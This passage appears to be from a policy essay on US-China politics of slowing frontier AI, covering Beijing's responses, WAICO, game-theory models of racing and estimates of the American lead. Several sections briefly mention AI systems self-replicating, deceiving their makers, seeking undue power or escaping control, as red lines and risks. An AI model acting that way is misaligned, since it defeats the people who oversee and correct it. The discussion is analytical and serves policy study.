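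On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The timing of the posts lends the claim some support, and Mok remarked that the messages "almost seem coordinated". But a leader can praise a rival's essay without agreeing to produce less. The one clear promise that Altman matched was to admit evaluators, which doesn't by itself delay a product. The subscribers would have a stronger case if they found a private understanding about release dates.

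Even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about the conversations that pacing requires. Amodei wrote in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A good reason to keep any waiver narrow is that companies legally allowed to discuss release dates for their models could easily go on to discuss prices.

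A law that set the limits itself would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring with each other. Amodei's November outline takes this approach, but Congress would have to pass the law, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive. The law would probably also need the signature of a president who thinks a slowdown helps China. Without it, companies can legally slow down only one at a time. Downes quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is".

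## The Chinese case for development first and governance through the UN

Amodei's plan would keep China short of chips so that American companies could slow down. Beijing sees this as the leading country using safety as an excuse to keep a rival behind. China holds that AI must serve development, that the rules should be made in the UN and in bodies open to all states, and that safety must not become a pretext for holding China back. Xi set out most of this position in his Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

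### Why development comes first

China's economic growth has slowed and its population is ageing, so the government wants AI in factories, clinics and offices soon. Under the AI+ Initiative, it aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to Lee. Existing models could do much of that work, so a slowdown at the frontier would hinder the plan less than the phrase "development first" suggests, provided companies could keep using and adapting them.

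History makes the subject more sensitive. openDemocracy connects Chinese feelings about AI with the Century of Humiliation, the period from the 1840s to the 1940s when foreign powers forced concessions on a weaker China. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said one aim of selling chips to China was to make its developers "addicted" to American technology, a remark that recalled the Opium Wars.

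A freeze would also treat the two countries unequally. Suppose the United States has ten units of compute and China has two. If both stop adding chips, the United States keeps its five-to-one advantage for as long as the freeze lasts. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen in September that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. This is a sound objection to a freeze, and to Amodei's plan, which is meant to preserve the American lead. It is weaker against a common ceiling. If neither country could use more than two units, the United States would give up eight and China would give up none. The MIRI draft treaty works partly like this, since its limits on training runs are the same for everyone.

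China has taken up poorer countries' complaint that they are left out of AI governance. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Those countries have had no say in the rules, though an AI-designed pandemic would harm them as much as anyone. China's own claim to be a developing country is getting harder to sustain. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026* (2026) records that Mao welcomed China's first appearance in the UN's category of "very high human development" and said in the same answer that China was still the world's largest developing country.

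### Xi's Shanghai speech and the founding of WAICO

Xi restated the position on July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). In the speech's title, he promised a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*).

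*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, summarises Xi's speech in four points: countries should keep AI open so that everyone benefits, understand the risks and keep the technology controllable, respect different cultures, and govern by consensus. Kristy Loke, one of the group, thinks Xi was implicitly rejecting the idea that a few months' lead could decide an arms race. If he does reject it, he also has less to fear from a slowdown of a few months.

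Xi gave safety more attention in the speech than outsiders expected. He distinguished risks inside AI systems from risks outside them, which Loke thinks overlaps with Western worries about loss of control and misuse. One leading safety researcher joked at the conference that the remarks on safety "could have been written by me". In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. The day before, he had boasted to business leaders there of innovations that had "reached millions of households", according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

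On July 16, the day before the Shanghai speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia and Cuba, but no major Western democracy. WAICO is independent of the UN but invokes the principles of the UN Charter. Its main work, training and infrastructure for developing countries, places no limits on frontier AI. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa.

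Critics suspect that China is using such projects to win influence. The state broadcaster CCTV asked the ministry about this familiar charge on the day of the signing, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). Alvin Wang Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intent, but he points out that WAICO's programme closely matches a global AI fund that Guterres has proposed. He suggests that Western countries take part as observers. That seems sensible for training programmes, though it would not make a slowdown more likely.

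That month the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which received more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked capacity building first. A UN process run by governments would therefore probably suit China better than it would suit people who want a slowdown.

A framework that needs broad consensus would also take a long time, and a slowdown depends mainly on two countries. Governments could combine a two-country deal with the UN process, as they did for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries won some changes, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the result the following June. The government in Beijing did not yet hold China's seat at the UN. It denounced the treaty as a way for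 two superpowers to protect their monopoly and joined only in 1992, but it would be one of the two governments drafting an AI agreement.

### Beijing's replies, September to December

In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and the employee petition "Pacing the Frontier" all said safety might require slower development. Some Chinese media covered these statements, but the Chinese government issued none of its own, according to Zhuang and Sheehan. It responded only after Amodei's essay of September 12, which combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls.

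On September 14, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented this as a response to the American chief executives. Guo also called for open and inclusive development, but in Xinhua's account he did not say whether China would slow down.

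The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump was denouncing the slowdown at the time, although his officials shared Amodei's wish to keep the lead.

Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script" and accused it of concealing measures to contain China, though Amodei had listed them openly. The experts the paper interviewed made better points. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow it down, which is close to Shultz's objection. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is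 not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported experts' view that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. That is a fair description of Amodei and the Trump administration, but not of campaigners who want both countries to stop on equal terms.

Senior Chinese researchers responded at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on the pace of AI. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." He opposed restrictions that hinder development "simply because of one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). But he made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives.

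That exception could be large. Amodei worries most about models that help build their successors, and a model that did this without close supervision might well fall under the exception. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set. If so, officials could not apply Gao's restrictions until a model had already exceeded those boundaries.

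Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than a few chief executives, to decide the pace of AI development. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and room for innovation. But aviation regulators sometimes ground planes. China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash in March 2019, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Amodei's latest proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new capabilities, which would be fairly ordinary in aviation regulation.

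On December 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated decision to slow AI development. Spokesperson Mao Ning's full answer was two short paragraphs long (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026*, 2026).

| Issue | What Mao said |
|---|---|
| A coordinated slowdown | Neither yes nor no. She did not mention the pace of development |
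| A deal with the United States alone | She supported cooperation on AI safety at "the UN and other multilateral platforms", and did not exclude two-country talks |
| Loss of control | Safeguards against it need strengthening promptly |
| Regulation | It needs calibrating |
| Verification | Nothing |

She therefore ruled nothing out and committed China only to safeguards in general. "Calibrate" translates a Chinese phrase about getting the degree of regulation exactly right, which can mean avoiding too much as well as too little. The Chinese text appears in Zhang's (2026) report, *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* ("Does China agree to a coordinated slowing of AI development?"). The question in that report lacks the word "verifiable", which the English transcript includes, so the report's readers would not have learned that Amodei wanted a slowdown that each side could check.

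Mao's emphasis on the UN makes an early deal less likely, because Washington rejects global governance of AI. But Beijing already takes part in the SI Dialogue while asking for the UN to have a role, so it is willing to talk outside the UN too.

The next day, a reporter asked Mao about news that the CIA was helping American AI companies keep their lead. She responded much more sharply this time, criticising the pursuit of "absolute advantage and technological monopoly" and promising to safeguard China's right to development. Since September, the ministry has reacted much more strongly to measures against China than to the idea of slowing down.

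### Scientists, analysts and companies

Zhuang and Sheehan describe the mood among Chinese technology and policy specialists as "skepticism—rather than rejection". Some doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that a slowdown is feasible. A few influential people are privately interested in pacing, but the wider community is "in no way embracing" it.

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the Western scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. These unofficial (Track II) meetings began near Oxford in October 2023.

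At the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI systems. The systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. They also should not seek undue power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers. At a later dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

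These statements don't bind companies. Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model comes close to the first red line, and whether the plan crosses that line depends on how much human approval remains. The scientists also have limited influence on the government. Lee describes a small frontier-risk community with far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Xi wrote to Yao in 2024, but the purpose of the letter was to praise his teaching.

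The security bureaucracy has other priorities. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises "safe" AI may mean a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects. Lee similarly asks who would exercise the "human control" that Xi refers to.

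Chinese foreign policy analysts tend to favour dialogue with the United States without a comprehensive agreement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS, who studies relations with the United States, has long argued that the two governments should discuss AI risks while they compete, which is closer to parallel tracks than to a shared slowdown. Other Chinese sceptics worry less about AI becoming powerful than about it failing to deliver. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, found people in the media, universities and policy circles who doubted that the technology would bring the promised growth. They might welcome a slower build-out because it would waste less money.

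Company heads mostly want more chips. Graylin found in Shanghai that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with government rules. Several people there told him that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more compute, because developers who are short of it cut corners. The argument has some merit because testing a model takes chips, but a company that received more could use them all to train a bigger model.

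Some of these companies are very ambitious. Thompson reports that, in a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was devoted to building AGI. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Thompson's readers that many Chinese researchers expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. People who expect this will see less need for an emergency brake on software.

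### Coordination, or chips and standing?

Beijing may want real coordination and object only to American terms. The Party has good reason to fear a technology it can't control. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers the language on existential risk in the November *Qiushi* article the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though the article did not call for slowing down. Several of Graylin's contacts volunteered support for an international safety evaluation standard like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. They were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

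China has also accepted a freeze before while it was behind. In 1996 it stopped nuclear testing and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, having conducted 45 tests compared with more than a thousand by the United States. But it completed a final series of tests before stopping, despite international protests. The precedent suggests that Beijing can accept a permanent disadvantage in numbers once it thinks it has enough, but it gives little reason to expect a slowdown in the next year.

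Others think Beijing is using safety diplomacy to gain chips and standing. The requests Graylin heard in Shanghai support this view. His contacts most often asked for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, and they also asked for access to TSMC's factories. WAICO gives China a leading role among developing countries without limiting what Chinese laboratories build.

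On August 30, a social media account affiliated with CCTV said the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Stricter audits of American companies would be good for safety, but the demand also gave Beijing a way to postpone talks and blame Washington. The first session took place within weeks, with no sign that the United States had met the condition, so the demand may have been an opening negotiating position or just one outlet's view.

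The two readings are compatible, because a government can fear AI and still want something in return for its cooperation. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong to conclude that its offers are worthless. He would judge each arrangement by whether it improves on the present and lets the two sides check something they can't check now. A safety evaluation that both countries recognised could pass that test. Removing companies from export lists is more doubtful, because the United States would be giving up something real for goodwill, although Graylin proposes a small, conditional trial that Washington could reverse.

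Beijing has also never had to accept or refuse a slowdown, because Washington has not offered one on equal terms. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that China, like him, wanted to leave AI as it was. In the December answer, Mao neither confirmed nor denied that claim.

### How outsiders judge what Chinese leaders think

Foreign analysts have to work from speeches, Party journals, policy documents and conversations with people who advise the government. Official statements are carefully prepared but leave room for several policies, as Mao's did. Private conversations can be franker, but foreigners meet only some of the people who matter, and Chinese experts who enjoy talking to Americans about AI safety are unlikely to be typical.

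Public debate in China is also a poor guide. Lawfare notes that the Chinese state suppresses dissent and that the heads of its AI companies quietly build products rather than philosophise about how AI will transform society. If Chinese engineers have not published a petition like "Pacing the Frontier", that is weak evidence of how many of them are worried.

Even close observers hedge their claims about what Chinese leaders think. Sheehan argues in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of unemployment has spread from ordinary people to senior officials, but adds "as best as we can tell" about the officials. He hedges even though Chinese policy documents discuss unemployment openly. Anyone who claims to know what Xi privately thinks about superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, has much less evidence.

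Beijing's actions are better evidence of its priorities than its speeches on human control, especially actions that require a sacrifice. One example would be ordering a leading company to delay a model because it had failed a test for loss of control. Beijing's choice of delegates to the SI Dialogue will also be evidence. Officials who write China's AI rules could act on what they learned there, while trade negotiators would be better placed to ask for chips.

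According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders put economic stimulus first after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. When DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave them new confidence, they promised to create and improve AI laws, while also pushing local governments to adopt AI faster. Two episodes are limited evidence, but if the pattern holds, Beijing will be most willing to discuss limits when it feels it has caught up, and Amodei's chip controls are meant to keep it from catching up.

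## Whether the country that slows down first would lose

Bessent says America can't pause because China won't. Amodei would slow down, but only as much as America's lead allows. Both assume that a country that slows down alone will lose. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when that fear is a good reason to race.

### How one number changes the game

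Suppose each country must choose between slowing down and racing before it knows what the other will do. Each gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An American official who expects China to slow down should race, because 4 beats 3. One who expects China to race should race too, because 1 beats 0. Chinese officials face the same numbers, so both countries race and get 1 point each instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a country that is certain its rival will slow down still does better by racing.

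Now suppose that a country racing alone might lose control of the AI it builds, and that this danger lowers its average payoff from 4 to 2.

| This country's choice | Payoff if the rival slows down | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, ignoring the danger | 4 | 1 |
| Race, counting the danger | 2 | 1 |

(Only one number changes, to keep the example simple. A real loss of control would also hurt a country that had slowed down.)

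A country that expects its rival to slow down should now do the same, because 3 beats 2. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race. Call the chance that the rival slows down p. The average payoffs are then:

- slowing down: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- racing: 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = p + 1

Slowing down is better when 3p is greater than p + 1, which means p is greater than one half. At 60 percent confidence, slowing down earns 1.8 points on average and racing earns 1.6. At 40 percent, slowing down earns 1.2 and racing earns 1.4.

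In either game, a country that slows down alone gets the worst result, but the rival's motive for racing differs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival wants to exploit the other country's restraint. In the second game, which theorists call a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, the rival races only if it fears that the other country will.

How much a country would lose by coming second still matters in a trust dilemma. If a country that slowed down alone lost 4 points instead of getting 0, the probability p that its rival would also slow down would have to be more than five-sixths for slowing down to be the better choice (7p − 4 > p + 1). A government that fears permanent foreign domination will therefore want much stronger assurances than one that fears losing some export markets, even if both would prefer a joint slowdown.

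### What would show which game is real

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, gives a rule for how likely a catastrophe must be to make building superintelligence (in the researchers' sense) alone unattractive. If neither country builds it, nothing changes. If one builds it alone, it either wins a prize or causes a catastrophe. When the catastrophe is exactly as bad as the prize is good, building alone stops being attractive once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent when the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent when it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that a leader who hoped AI would let him escape ageing might value the prize far more than his country would.

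The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has a more detailed version. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let A be the value of building AGI first and B the value of coming second. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a hasty one, and if either country is hasty, both suffer damage c. Racing is always the better choice when

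(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 6, and x is 0.3. A country then gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 by hurrying, so the game becomes a trust dilemma once the shared damage exceeds 0.8. If second place is worth nothing, the damage has to exceed 2.

Researchers can look for evidence on each part of this formula. The gap between first and second place depends largely on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Others expect spies to copy any advantage quickly. If either view is right, a country could survive coming second. The value of x depends on how much speed a company gains by skipping precautions. If companies with embedded evaluators keep up with those without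 them, skipping precautions gains very little speed. Tests and incidents are the best evidence about the damage, though the Hugging Face break-in was very far from a catastrophe.

However, leaders act on what they believe, and the two governments could believe they are in different games. Trump says that the dangers "won't happen". On that view, the expected damage is near zero and racing is the obvious choice. If Beijing fears loss of control more than he does, it might prefer a joint slowdown but still race because it can see that Washington will race.

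The two countries might race even if they agreed about the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries racing remains a stable outcome however large the damage is, because a country that slows down alone suffers the damage anyway. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that companies also race if the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. When Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose repeatedly, restraint was easier to sustain while AGI seemed distant and careful development brought large benefits in the meantime, which favours reaching an agreement early.

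### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of an American race often expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that assumption, along with the assumption that governments are rational and care most about survival. They then argue that it makes racing a mistake, for three reasons:

- **War.** If China believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack American data centres and chip factories first.
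- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people who controlled the system could overpower their own country's courts and legislature. The United States might win the race and lose its democracy.

Both countries should therefore strongly prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this by giving each country 10 points if both refrain from racing and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Their printed table gives the 2 to the country that refrains, which contradicts their text. With the numbers in the text, a country does better by refraining if the chance that its rival also refrains is more than one in nine. So even inspections that are far from perfect could give each country enough confidence to hold back.

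A rational government could still end up racing. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If both outcomes are equally disastrous, Washington will build it. A treaty that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse that decision, even though superintelligence would be just as dangerous.

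This reasoning is strong against people who expect a decisive advantage. It is much weaker against those who want America to have better AI in general, a goal that Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. They also expected a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, which now seems doubtful because the companies trying to build superintelligence sell the same models to ordinary customers.

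### When knowing more makes a race worse

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that better information about a rival could intensify the race, contrary to Sheehan's hope that it will calm the race.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also measures enmity between teams on a scale from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

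In a hypothetical race, two teams are bitter enemies (enmity 1) who know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose complete safety, the other team would cut its own safety level to just under 0.7 to overtake it, because a nearly 70 percent chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile, which happens at 0.3 and leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster would be 40 percent, so a narrower lead is more dangerous.

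If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, it can't tell whether a cut in safety would change the result. It does know that the cut would make victory more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum skill | Neither knows any skill levels | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
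| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

It is always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. In the last row, where skill matters little and the teams are less hostile, sharing everything is safer than each team knowing only its own skill.

Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Sheehan mostly because they consider a different kind of information. The teams in their model can't negotiate and already know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, so they can learn only how close the race is. Sheehan wants each government to learn whether the other understands the danger and what it is doing about it. In a trust dilemma, that is the most useful thing to know, because each country slows down only if it expects the other to. It wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country would race even if it trusted its rival to slow down.

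The safest exchange would therefore cover safeguards and reveal little about progress. Officials can't separate the two completely, because a test showing that an AI model can't yet help design a pathogen also shows how capable it is. But companies already publish test scores when they release a model, so each country has a fair idea of the other's public capabilities. Talking about safeguards adds less to that knowledge than one might expect from the theoretical model.

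*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence about how people behave in such races. The experiment had 338 people play in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. This risk was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players were no more careful when the cap was 90 percent than when it was 60, although the researchers had predicted they would be.

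Players took more risks after their opponent had taken one. They also tended to take more when they were behind, though the evidence for that was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had not registered either prediction in advance, and people playing for small stakes may not behave as governments would. Still, one would expect players in a trust dilemma to copy a rival's last move.

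### How large the American lead is

Recent estimates of the American lead range from almost nothing to most of a year. Most compare the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, with the best closed models, which are American.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall test scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier closed models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities of open and closed models | 6–7 months |
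| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General abilities of open and closed models | 4 months |
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 data | Users' votes on American and Chinese models | 2.7 percent |

Both Epoch figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Stanford figure, unlike the others, measures a difference in scores, not time. Stanford HAI wrote that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports the underlying scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The scores come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

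The 39-point gap is 2.7 percent of 1,464, but that percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any model. Such ratings are usually read to mean that, with a 39-point lead, people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a narrow lead in user preference, and it does not show how the models compare on hard tasks that most users never try.

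The lead seems larger for dangerous skills. Epoch found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model for cyber tasks, matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older Chinese models and put them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Amodei's estimate in May was 6 to 12 months, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

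The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so public tests may understate the lag. All these estimates leave out unreleased models.

For a slowdown meant to reduce catastrophic risk, the cyber estimates are more relevant than users' votes, so six months is a reasonable figure for a worked example. Six months is not an enormous advantage in ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, which means closed models could manage tasks about 1.74 times as long.

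### Spending the lead

Suppose America leads by six months and cuts its speed in half. After a year it has made six months' worth of progress. If China keeps going at full speed, it has made twelve months' worth, and the lead is gone. If China drops to three-quarters speed because it has less new American work to learn from, it has made nine months' worth, and America still leads by three months.

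The extra time America gains by slowing down before China catches up equals America's lead divided by the share of China's progress that doesn't depend on America's. If none of China's progress depends on America's, a six-month lead gives America six extra months. If half of it does, as in the three-quarters example, the same lead gives twelve. A sharper slowdown uses up the lead sooner but doesn't change the total extra time.

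Raschka's three-month lead would give America three months if China's progress were independent of America's, and six if half of it depended on America. To get the year or two that Amodei hopes for from a three-month lead alone, America would have to be responsible for between three-quarters and seven-eighths of China's progress.

The calculation probably overstates how much an American slowdown would slow China at first. A follower six months behind still has six months of the leader's existing models and papers to learn from. Chinese companies might not slow down much until they had learned what they could from these, and by then most of the American lead would be gone.

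Using up the whole lead could also leave both countries in a dangerous position. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two countries that either pause or race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from racing. When the countries are almost level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. When one is well ahead and afraid of catastrophe, it may pause while the other races to overtake it, so the country that slows down first could lose. If both fear catastrophe enough, a joint pause becomes stable, and if they fear it even more, each pauses whatever the other does.

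The researchers found that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier, because neither country can be confident of winning a sprint. By this reasoning, each breakthrough that makes superintelligence look achievable also makes restraint harder, unless it frightens governments enough to compensate. (Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Their model still leaves plenty of room for a race.)

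### What China is racing for

The case for racing depends heavily on what China would do if America slowed down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It points out that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls used in the nuclear arms race. Like Transformer, it says much of the talk of a Chinese race comes from the United States.

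China's AI+ Initiative, which aims to get AI into factories and offices, supports the view that Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence to decide the world's future. Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models' weights also supports it, since a government that did expect this would have good reason to stop them from giving their best models to everyone, including the US military. But a shortage of computing power also helps explain why the companies publish, and Beijing could quickly change its policy of letting them.

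Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, clearly want more than widespread use of AI. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. That money also pays for ordinary cloud computing. Still, the claim that China is not racing fairly describes the government's published plans, but not these companies.

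In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further and argue that the US and China aren't in a race and that racing wouldn't be worthwhile. They may be right about Beijing's aims, but a country can catch up with one that has slowed down without racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies could pass their American rivals within months just by improving their products at the usual speed.

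Beijing's aims matter more for a joint slowdown than for a unilateral one. If China mainly wants to spread existing AI through its economy, it has less to gain from racing while the United States slows down. It is then more likely to hold back, and Washington can more easily believe that it will. This could change if the United States openly declared a race.

### The threat of sabotage

A country that slows down might protect itself by threatening to stop its rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that any major power would sabotage another's attempt to seize dominance with AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A threatened government could start by spying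 and secretly spoiling training runs, then use cyber weapons against data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

The threat of sabotage could change the payoffs in the same way as the danger of losing control. If sabotage worked half the time and left a lone racer with nothing, the racer's average payoff would fall from 4 to 2. If it worked more than a quarter of the time, the average would fall below the 3 points available from a joint slowdown.

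Critics doubt that either government could make the threat work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft treaty, listed changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is knowing when to act, because a missile launch is easy to recognise but a bid for dominance might look like a company training its next product. Defenders can reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that governments already spy on each other's laboratories. This is a good answer as long as dangerous training needs enormous sites, but it becomes weaker if better methods make such training possible with fewer chips.

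Sabotage might also fail, because a company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and restart training elsewhere. Judging by the one-in-four figure, a threat can deter without being certain to succeed, but it has to last as long as the rival keeps trying. An attacker that delayed a project by only a month would gain little and start a serious conflict.

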